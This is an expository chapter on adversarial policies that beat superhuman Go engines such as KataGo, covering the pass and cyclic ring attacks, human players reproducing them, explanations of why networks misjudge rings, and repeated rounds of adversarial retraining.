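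A random network would lose every game against the finished KataGo and learn little. The researchers therefore started the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one when it won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the final network without search, they gave KataGo 2 visits of search, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072, now requiring a 75% win rate before each increase. The adversary also learned to predict other features of the game, such as who would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost.

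The researchers recorded how much computing the adversary used and checked whether it could also beat opponents weaker than KataGo. They did this to distinguish an exploit from a faster way to train a stronger Go player, which would have been a useful discovery of a different kind.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the GPU time used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

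The adversary program won by getting KataGo to pass too early. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, the adversary takes a small territory in one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The adversary scores its whole corner because there are no enemy stones in it, but neither player scores the empty points in KataGo's much larger area, because the adversary's stones are still there.

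In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's far smaller network predicted these results almost perfectly, so the positions are not inherently too hard for a neural network to evaluate.

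A little search was enough to protect KataGo. With 8 visits, it still lost 88% of its games to an adversary that simulated its search exactly. With 16 visits it lost 8%, and with 32 or more the attack no longer worked.

The researchers also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then won none of 1,000 games. The patch weakened KataGo slightly, as the patched engine won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither searched. It also created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to lead the patched engine into such positions.

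### Whether the early pass was a mistake

Many Go players thought the first attack was a scoring trick, because KataGo would have won under the rules people use. In the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, some commenters argued that KataGo had played by human rules while the researchers scored the game by different ones. The user ChristianKl considered the result a success for KataGo, since it had behaved as its human users would want.

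Tony Wang replied that the adversary had won by a technicality, but under the rules KataGo was trained on. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and according to Wang, none of the area-scoring rules it has supported would give KataGo the win in the published games. KataGo also has an option to pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents, but the researchers had switched it off. One critic who had blamed a difference in rules checked the definitions and withdrew the objection.

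The disagreement is about KataGo's goal. If it is to win under the rules it was given, passing was a mistake, and anyone who knows those rules can name a better move, such as capturing one of the weak groups. Passing was reasonable if the goal is to give people a pleasant game. The first reading fits this experiment better because the researchers explicitly told KataGo which rules applied.

A better objection in the same discussion is that the version of KataGo that lost played without search, while its network is meant to guide a search and few people use it alone. The positions are also so rare in self-play that the network may have had little chance to learn them. One commenter reported that KataGo's creator could at first reproduce the bad passes only without search.

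The pass attack therefore shows that KataGo's network without search is not efficient relative to a person who understands the scoring. That network is only about as strong as a weak professional, so the result is little evidence about whether a superhuman engine is efficient.

### The cyclic attack

Once the patch stopped KataGo from losing by passing early, the researchers repeated the training against the patched version to see whether the adversary would find another way to win. It learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones.

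| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games the adversary won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | unpatched | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | unpatched | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | unpatched | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The results against the unpatched engine rule out the patch as the cause. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, and ELF used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals. More search does help KataGo, but slowly. With only 50 games in each of the last two rows, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance.

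The strongest version of this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the total used to train KataGo. Most of that time was spent running KataGo's compute-heavy searches in the later stages of training. The adversary needed fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had played. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits.

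Scoring rules can't explain KataGo's losses, because the adversary captures its stones during play and human scoring gives the same winner. In the sample games against KataGo with ten million visits on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points. It lost two games, by 127.5 and 282.5 points, because it has given up nearly everything by the time its plan fails.

### A game in words

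In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the adversary played White against the patched KataGo, which used 1,600 visits. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. A strong human player in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

On move 20 the adversary began building a small group in the upper left that any normal player would consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre. KataGo surrounded the small group, and its stones gradually joined into a ring.

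From move 74 on, the adversary took more than a hundred moves to enclose this ring from the outside. KataGo's stones, caught between the group inside and the new white stones outside, had fewer and fewer liberties. KataGo could still have saved them with a simple move, and would then have won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover.

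In all ten of the adversary's losses that the researchers examined, it had built the ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but failed to, sometimes because its model of KataGo, which left out search, predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but often with moves it might have played anyway to tidy up a won game. Even KataGo's wins are therefore weak evidence that it had detected the threat.

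Earlier in training, the adversary used a different attack, trying to capture large groups by surrounding them with many small threats. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The final adversary fails to win on boards smaller than 12×12, where it does not set up the ring.

### What KataGo gets wrong

For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture.

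Someone who knows that KataGo is playing this adversary can predict the error. Let e be KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning at some point in the middle of the game, and let x be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Unpatched, with 4,096 visits, KataGo wins only 2.7% of these games, so if e is 0.99,

E(x − e) = 0.027 − 0.99 = −0.963

An efficient estimate would give zero. The error is close to the largest possible, and its direction is known in advance. Anyone who knew who the opponent was could correct it without looking at the board.

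People can also name better moves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, judged that a player with only a few months' experience might have found a move that saved the ring in the game above. Making the ring safe while there is still time would help in many other games too.

KataGo's own search can find some of these moves too, if it runs long enough. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance with 1,600 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the adversary had adapted to opponents that search more. When it beat KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to escape came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six at 1,600 visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

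Rings of this kind are very rare in normal games, which helps explain why players had not found the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to study, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. The attack shows that an opponent making only legal moves from an empty board can reliably lead KataGo to positions that a beginner would evaluate more accurately than KataGo does. It doesn't show that people can correct KataGo in positions that strong players normally reach.

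### Comparison with the earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had used a similar method on their version of AlphaZero. Their attacker won 90% of its Go games when the victim did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues added victims from different stages of training to the method. More importantly, they patched the first weakness before looking for another.

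The evidence that KataGo was superhuman is also clearer than the evidence for AlphaZero. The AlphaZero program was never released and had not played KataGo or any human. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits by comparing it with three other programs. Depending on the comparison, it would have ranked around the top 300 human players, close to the very best, or slightly above Lee Sedol.

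Like the results of Timbers and colleagues, the adversary's win rates give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side has Black equally often, the fair value of Go is zero and the highest possible exploitability is 1. A win rate of 97.3% then puts KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits at no less than

0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946

and a rate of 72% at ten million visits gives 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, though that figure rests on only 50 games. By this measure, KataGo at 4,096 visits is almost as exploitable as a player who resigns every game, while remaining far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

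### Why beginners can beat the adversary

By the Elo formula, a program that beats KataGo 97.3% of the time should be rated about 620 points above it. KataGo is rated at least 4,500 at that setting, so the adversary would be rated above 5,100, nearly 1,300 points above the best human.

The adversary plays like a novice. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked around 17 kyu. Kyu grades run from about 30 for complete beginners down to 1, just below the dan grades. A novice on the team also beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The earlier pass adversary was even weaker against people. The project website's *Human games* page shows Tony Wang beating it by 314.5 and 253.5 points, on a board with 361 points.

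The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary had found a better way to play Go, it should have beaten amateurs easily. It wins only against a player who lets a surrounded ring of stones die, and almost any human would save the ring or gain enough elsewhere to win without it.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves in these games. The researchers doubted that a better model of human players would have helped much. Their doubt seems justified, since the attack does not even work well against every version of KataGo. Late in the adversary's training, a small early KataGo network lost to it far less often than the final network did, apparently because the small network made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, some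 of which happened to save the large group.

Experts disagree about how surprising such a circle is. In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit, and some researchers had argued that in games like Go, circles become less common as players get stronger. But specialists in multi-agent systems had long known that simple self-play can fail to produce unexploitable play. One of them criticized the first version of the paper for rediscovering a textbook fact. The team replied that most of the machine learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail.

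### Results against other engines

To test whether the attack depended on a fault peculiar to KataGo, the researchers had the same adversary play two other superhuman engines without further training. Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, had up to 40,000 visits per move, and ELF OpenGo had 80,000.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, or 6.1%, and 5 of 142 against ELF, or 3.5%. A player of 17 kyu would normally have no realistic chance of winning even one of these games, and the best professionals almost never beat such engines. The weakness therefore extends beyond KataGo. All three engines learned by self-play with similar networks and search, which may be why they share it.

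The adversary had a serious handicap in these games because its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, and Leela Zero and ELF often played different ones. Its low win rates may show that it adapts poorly, not that the two engines are nearly immune to the attack. A person who understands the plan can adjust it when an engine replies unexpectedly, and people have since used it to beat both engines by hand.

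## People who beat Go engines by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, learned the cyclic attack by studying records of the adversary's games. He then played several engines without a computer's help.

FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* gives his rank as 6 dan, which Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places one level below the top amateur ranking. The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares him to an international master in chess. He is much stronger than most Go players, but if he played normally he would have no realistic chance against engines that beat the best professionals.

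Pelrine's longest series was on KGS, a public Go server, against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available there. The bot ran a customized version of KataGo and had no connection with the researchers. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, according to *Human games*, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that the Financial Times gave the same count in February 2023, though Engadget calls the opponent simply KataGo.

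Pelrine also gave the bot handicap stones, extra moves the weaker player makes before the game begins. He won with handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A top professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

He beat KataGo when it was using 100,000 visits per move. It was running a network that Wu had recently trained for a tournament, which was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had attacked. He also beat Leela Zero when it was using 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against it when it was using 4,096.

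Luck can't explain these results. Even a player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win six or more out of nine only about once in 16,000 sets of nine games, and Pelrine's chances in normal play were surely far lower. The true winning rates are uncertain, though, because the samples are small. A record of 14 wins in 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as 68%, and the website shows one win against each engine at 100,000 visits but doesn't list the number of attempts.

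Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary, which won 8 of 132 games. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero searched about ten times as much in most of the adversary's games as in Pelrine's nine-game series. Still, it supports the suspicion that the adversary scored low because it adapted poorly to a new opponent.

### How a player carries out the attack

The essay on superhuman Go engines gives a recipe that a person can follow:

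1. Build a small group inside the engine's territory, with just enough eye space to live.
2. Let the engine surround it. Meanwhile, place a loose outer circle of stones around the engine's surrounding stones. The outer circle needs no eyes of its own as long as the engine can't break through it to the rest of the board.
3. Start filling the liberties of the engine's ring, even if a count suggests that you will lose the race to capture.
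4. The engine will often play elsewhere, with the small, safe moves it makes when far ahead. Answer its serious threats and ignore the rest.
5. Once the ring can no longer escape, finish the capture.

The inner group can be dead, as it usually was when the adversary began its attack, and the essay mentions this as an alternative. A living group is more reliable because the engine can't save its ring by capturing the stones inside.

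Wang and colleagues add that, throughout the game, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result. Pelrine's only loss on KGS came from failing to do this.

They also show how the plan unfolded in four of his games. The numbers in the table are moves by both players together.

| Opponent | Inner group or frame of the ring in place | Ring surrounded | Engine resigns |
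|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| KGS bot, no handicap | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| KGS bot, nine stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

This plan is slow. Pelrine needed roughly 90 to 100 moves to get from the first stage to the second, and the engines played another 43 to 104 moves before resigning. For part of that time they could still have saved their stones.

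Getting a strong engine to complete a ring is the hardest step to picture. In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had arranged the stones by move 95 so that filling the remaining gap was KataGo's best move. KataGo made its mistake later, when it failed to protect the ring.

His encirclements were far from perfect. Against Leela Zero, he passed up a safer connecting move to surround the ring, and Leela Zero could still have survived after he closed the circle by capturing one of the groups that formed it. In the nine-stone game, the bot could easily have made its ring safe or captured important white stones. Both engines missed these chances, so the attack can apparently succeed despite some technical errors.

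### How much skill it takes

Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. The essay's author tells readers that they probably couldn't do it themselves, but thinks the method is reliable for someone with good basic skills. The player has to make a small group live, keep stones from breaking out, judge when a capture has become unavoidable, and keep count of the territory. These are ordinary Go skills, and the player doesn't need professional-level ability in any of them.

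Players on the forum of the Online Go Server (OGS) tried the attack soon after seeing the adversary's games. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one player got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but still lost because he had neglected the rest of the board. Another posted a win against a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts per move, a measure of search close to visits. This is probably the 5-kyu player's success that a participant mentions in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

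A 5-kyu player is an ordinary club player, many grades below Pelrine. KataGo may not be superhuman with so little search, since the researchers estimate that it surpasses the best human at around 128 visits. But its network alone already plays like a weak professional, who would normally win every game against a 5-kyu player.

Wang and colleagues list independent wins by other people using the cyclic attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) link to games against Sai and FineArt in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili seems to have beaten several versions of KataGo even after giving them nine handicap stones. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs*, an online discussion, describes a demonstration by Nick Sibicky, another strong amateur, that anyone with a basic grasp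 of Go should be able to follow.

These reports omit the number of failed attempts, so we can't tell from them how often a typical player would succeed. They do show that the attack doesn't depend on a talent unique to Pelrine or on a fault in one engine. FAR AI reports that Pelrine later learned to carry out another of the researchers' attacks by hand and used it to beat a version of KataGo that its developers had retrained to resist the original attack.

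### Weaknesses that people already knew

Wang and colleagues had not heard of the problem with rings until their adversary began to exploit it, but David Wu, who created KataGo, had already heard of it.

Go players call a ring-shaped group a two-headed dragon when it lives with two eyes that would be false in an ordinary group, where the opponent could eventually force the owner to fill them in. In the dragon the eyes are real because the stones around each one are connected the long way round the ring. luigi's forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* reproduces a post in which Wu writes that engines of AlphaZero's type were already known to misjudge such positions often. He had tested Leela Zero, ELF and, as he recalls, MiniGo around 2020 or 2021, and all made the same error. He thinks the adversary was new only because it was the first program to play for such positions automatically.

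Two other weaknesses were better known. One involves the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player threatens to capture stones that have a single way out, and each escape leads to the same threat one step further along a diagonal, which can go on for dozens of moves. The fleeing stones die if they reach the edge of the board. If they reach a friendly stone first, they escape, usually with disastrous results for the attacker. People find ladders easy to follow because nearly every move is forced, but the outcome depends on what lies on the far side of the board.

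Engines often misjudged ladders even with thousands of visits. According to a participant in the OGS thread, some players specialized in luring Leela Zero into ladders. Wu solved the basic problem by adding a hand-written routine that identifies for KataGo's network which stones a ladder can capture.

The other is the flying dagger, a very complicated opening sequence named after the professional Mi Yuting. A player who doesn't know certain unusual moves comes out of it at a disadvantage. Wu added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training. Smaller KataGo networks predate this correction and can still misjudge the opening, as a participant explains in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*.

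People therefore knew before 2022 that strong Go engines made errors a person could describe and predict. But a member of Wang's team, commenting on the essay, called the cyclic attack the first exploit they knew of that consistently beats top programs using plenty of search and doesn't require the player to repeat a specific sequence of moves.

### Relative to whom KataGo was inefficient

Knowing a position that an engine misjudges isn't enough to beat the engine. Wang and colleagues constructed an example by hand, in which Black has several separate groups and can win by connecting them. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black joins those two, and otherwise Black joins any two. A beginner could follow this rule, yet KataGo loses 40% of its games as Black when it plays itself from this position. An opponent can't use the position, though, because nothing like it would arise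 in a real game.

A player who wants to win with the cyclic attack has to get the engine to form a ring, capture the ring, and be ahead once he has done so. Let r be the probability of the ring, c the probability of capturing it if it forms, and w the probability that the capture is enough to win. His chance of winning this way is

r × c × w

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in question arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A player who waited for one to appear would therefore beat KataGo this way less than once in a thousand games, even if he recognized and captured every such ring and always won as a result. Pelrine captured a ring in all 15 of his games on KGS without handicap, and won 14 of them. The capture itself takes some skill, but he differs from earlier players mainly in how often rings arose in his games, because he had learned from the adversary's games how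 to produce them on demand.

This makes it possible to say more exactly which observers could correct KataGo.

Wu could already predict the direction of some of KataGo's errors in 2021. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, he advises people to think of the problem as a consistent misevaluation rather than a weakness. KataGo rates a ring as more alive than it is, whichever side owns it. He says it will therefore leave its own ring undefended, and should also miss chances to kill an opponent's ring. Someone on the forum had noticed such missed chances in the adversary's games, where KataGo played elsewhere or began a complicated fight when it could simply have captured a large group.

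KataGo was thus not epistemically efficient relative to Wu, at least in a domain that includes positions with rings. It wasn't instrumentally efficient there either, since even a fairly new player can often find the move that saves an endangered ring. In the narrower domain of positions that normally arise between strong players, these errors were too rare to matter much.

Most other players had neither Wu's knowledge nor the adversary's plan, and nobody has shown that they could correct KataGo in a way that won games. This does not establish that KataGo was efficient relative to them, because few had a reason to spend months looking for a way to beat it. Go players mainly used it to practice and to analyze their games. The adversary played more than a million games in its search. Nobody knows what a group of strong amateurs would have found if they had started from Wu's observation about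 two-headed dragons and tried as persistently.

After November 2022, anyone could study the adversary's games. Pelrine studied them without access to KataGo's network, and this was enough to make KataGo clearly inefficient relative to him in games from the empty board.

### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

The essay's title makes the stronger claim that there are probably no superhuman Go programs. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus also took Pelrine's wins as a sign that "superhuman" intelligence isn't always what people think.

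Readers of the essay objected to an earlier version's claim that Go was no longer "solved", because a game is solved only when its outcome under perfect play is known, which was never true of Go. The author then changed the title. A commenter also argued that the problem might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew this after a member of Wang's team described the results against Leela Zero and ELF. The same team member mentioned a video in which FineArt and another Chinese engine, Golaxy, also misjudge rings. Nobody seems to have reported a win against Golaxy, so the evidence shows only that its evaluations can be wrong.

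The strongest objection is about who deserves the credit. The commenter found the title misleading because a computationally intensive search had discovered the strategy and Pelrine had only carried it out.

The essay's author replied that this is ordinary preparation. If he were going to play Magnus Carlsen, he would study Carlsen's games with a computer and play any refutation it found of one of Carlsen's favourite openings. If he won, nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen, or give the credit to a friend who had helped him prepare or the writer of a book where he had found the line.

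The commenter was not convinced. He thought that if someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program to find ways to beat Carlsen, that much help would make it unclear whether the person was the one winning.

The author answered that a player can't memorize a whole tree of winning variations, so the computer has to give him something short enough to remember and general enough to apply in positions he has never seen. When a human teacher provides this, we call it a strategy, and playing well is mostly learning and applying strategies. The author accepted, though, that if the computer found two absurd opening moves that made Carlsen have a stroke, playing them would not count as beating him at chess.

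The author has the stronger argument on this point. Pelrine had learned a strategy. His games differ from one another and from the adversary's, he had to judge for himself when a ring was ready to be captured, and his opponents included engines that the adversary hardly ever beat. The stroke example doesn't fit, because capturing a large group is a normal way to win at Go.

But as another commenter noted, Carlsen might well have an answer ready for the supposed refutation. He would also notice after a loss or two what his opponent was doing and change his play. The KataGo network that Pelrine faced learned nothing between games, so the same plan kept working. Pelrine's 14 wins therefore reflect both the network's blind spot and its inability to learn from defeat. Both count against its efficiency, but a machine with the same blind spot that learned as it played might have lost only a few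 games.

The commenter is right that no person is known to have found a way to beat KataGo before a machine did. The essay's wording could suggest to a casual reader that strong amateurs had caught up with the engines. Gleave and colleagues are more careful, saying that an engine can usually surpass top professionals and still do worse than an amateur in certain situations.

Whether such an engine is superhuman then depends mostly on the definition. If the word means that the program always beats people, as on Yudkowsky's scale, the engines that people defeated with this attack were not superhuman. They were superhuman by a wide margin, even after Pelrine's wins, if it means that the program beats the best players when they play normally. The title is true only in the stricter sense, but most people who call an engine superhuman mean the looser one.

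### What the wins show about the fourth test

The fourth test is whether a person can beat the engine, and a person could beat the Go engines of 2022 and early 2023. Pelrine knew before each game which error he would aim for, steered the game towards it and won far more often than luck would explain. This is much stronger evidence of inefficiency than any of the chess cases. Edwards needed days of analysis and an engine to check his ideas, while Pelrine made his decisions alone during the game and could repeat the result.

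Rings were a curiosity until players learned to create them from an empty board. Since then, a Go engine has had to handle them to beat a well-prepared opponent, so one cannot defend the engines by limiting the domain to positions that arise in real games either. That defense does work for a chess fortress that nobody can force Stockfish to enter.

The case also shows that the absence of known human wins against an engine is weak evidence that it has no exploitable flaw. From 2019 to 2022, KataGo's results against people looked much as they would have without the flaw.

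## Why Go engines misjudge rings of stones, and attempts to repair them

KataGo judges ordinary capturing fights very well, but its mistakes with rings are too consistent to be accidents. David Wu, its creator, has proposed an explanation, and researchers have since tested part of it. The explanation suggests that training KataGo on more rings could repair the problem. Wu and an outside team have both tried this, but newly trained adversaries then beat the repaired networks.

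### Counting liberties on a chain and on a ring

Wu set out his hypothesis in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined the information at every point on the board with that of its immediate neighbours. Information from further away arrived only by passing from neighbour to neighbour over many layers.

To judge a fight, the network must count a group's liberties. Wu thinks it learned to pass partial counts along the stones of the group and add them up. This works on any group that branches like a tree, but not on one that links back to itself.

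Suppose five stones stand in a row, each with one liberty that no other stone touches. At every step, each stone adds its own liberty to the number it last received from the left and sends the sum to its right neighbour. It does the same in the other direction. A stone's total is its own liberty plus the latest number from each neighbour. The middle stone reaches the correct total, 5, after two steps, but an end stone needs four because the count from the far end has to cross four links. The totals then stay at 5 because nothing can arrive from beyond the ends.

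Now join the ends. The group still has five liberties, but the counts have nowhere to stop. After t steps, every stone has received t from each side, so its total is

2t + 1

| Steps | Middle of the chain | End of the chain | Any stone in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 21 |

Stopping after two steps would give the right answer for this ring but the wrong one for the end of the chain. A ring on a real board has more than five stones, but double counting can still happen because a stone with no liberty of its own passes the count on. It starts once the counts have travelled about halfway round, and a network with dozens of layers has enough steps for that.

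To count liberties correctly on a ring, the messages would have to record which liberties they already include. That is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity, and training offers little reward for it because endangered large rings are rare. Wu says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

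If Wu is right, KataGo evaluates an endangered ring as if it had many more liberties than it does. This would explain why KataGo plays elsewhere while the ring is running out of liberties, and why its evaluation drops sharply only when the search reaches the capture.

### The evidence for the hypothesis

Breaking the ring removes the error. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, while the group inside stayed surrounded. KataGo then evaluated them correctly. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the group inside.

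Wang and colleagues also changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. This altered the score by at most one point and did not change the best moves or any group's liberties, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The essay expressed doubt that liberty counting fully explains the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so his hypothesis predicts that KataGo would solve them.

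Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal numbers for such pairs of positions. In layer 25, the numbers were fairly similar. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board, and two or three of these channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the network with a later one that had trained on rings, but not when the ring was already broken and they changed another stone.

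Some channels in the network therefore react specifically to closed rings, but nobody has shown that they count liberties. The error may also begin earlier, since the old and retrained networks already differ noticeably around layer 21.

Wu was more than 70% confident that the error comes from convolution together with a shortage of rings in the training data. His estimate allowed for the details of the counting being wrong. An engine without convolution can help to tell these two causes apart.

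### An engine without convolution

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer. A transformer can share information between any two parts of the board within a single layer, so the network does not have to pass a count from stone to stone. Wu had said he had no idea whether this would help.

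The researchers trained their 16-layer transformer only on games it played against itself, so it could not pick up the error from KataGo's games. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed a lot of search to play well. At 65,536 visits per move, they estimate its rating at 3974, compared with a human record of 3877. In three games against professionals, using settings that slightly weaken its play, it won two and lost the third after misplaying the flying dagger, an opening that had once troubled KataGo.

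The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer engine, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, nearly as often as it had beaten ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error. The retrained adversary still beat the transformer on 13×13 boards, although smaller boards should help if 16 layers are too few to take in a large ring as a whole. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a ring on an 11×11 board, in a position that Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, but only 1.7% when they swapped one stone to break the ring. At 2,048 visits, it also judged the position with the ring intact correctly. The researchers accept that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem.

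The experiment does not rule out faulty counting, because a transformer can also learn to pass partial counts along a group, and may well do so if this gives the right answer in nearly all its games. Convolution might then make the mistake more likely without being necessary for it. At equal playing strength, the transformer did seem slightly less vulnerable than a small convolutional network the team trained similarly.

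Ju, Wu (not KataGo's creator) and colleagues reported a larger benefit from alternating convolutional and transformer blocks in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). They tested a ten-block network of this kind on 24 of the original adversary's games. The attack succeeded 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The mean squared error in judging rings fell from 2.58 to 1.07. These figures come from old attacks, though, not from an adversary trained against the mixed network.

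Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the misjudgment. An engine that plays only itself may settle on a method of judging groups that both sides share, and neither side then has an incentive to explore the positions where that method fails. In their experiment, the transformer became vulnerable early in training, and further training made it stronger without making it less vulnerable.

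To save computation, Ju and colleagues trained the networks for their ring tests on a million games between strong human players instead of self-play. The convolutional network was still badly vulnerable, so self-play is not necessary for the error either. All these networks, whether trained on human games or self-play, had seen very few endangered rings. This shortage of examples is the part of Wu's explanation that has held up best.

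### Repairing KataGo with examples

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's public training run began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Wu chose the positions from Wang and colleagues' games. He spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties, and wondered whether such a small share would have any effect.

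Two months later he reported that many of KataGo's evaluations had shifted dramatically, although some kinds of ring were proving harder to learn. Go players kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged. As Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The original adversary had beaten the 2022 network in 97% of games, but by May 2023 it won none of 50 against the new network, even when that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games when its opponent used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when its opponent used 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

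The next two rounds went much the same way. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against KataGo's networks from the second half of 2023. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 against the December 2023 network, which had trained on rings for a year. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to the training, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against an opponent that searches so much had come to need a lot of compute.

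One of their attacks did not involve rings. To make the adversary more likely to find a new strategy, they started from an early version of it that had not yet settled on capturing rings. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo offers two stones and then needs to capture one back. The adversary arranges the position so that superko forbids this recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's input marks the moves that superko forbids, but Wu found that changing the version of the rule did not change the network's evaluations of these positions, although it changes who wins. His best guess is that the network had learned to ignore the rule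 because it almost never matters.

This again looks like a failure on cases too rare to affect training. It is easier to fix with search, because the damage follows within two or three moves. The attack's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits. After Wu added examples of the attack to the training, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

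Wu's method depends on a person choosing suitable positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried a repair that does not require this. They trained the 2022 KataGo network, the defender, against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final defender was slightly weaker in general play, with an estimated rating of 5017 at 4,096 visits, 107 points below the starting network.

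Every defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and with some search it usually also beat all the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play very poor Go. Each new adversary then found another way to capture rings, but three of the nine had little success once the defender searched even 16 positions. The ninth won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. No later defender trained against it, so nobody knows how well a tenth round would have worked.

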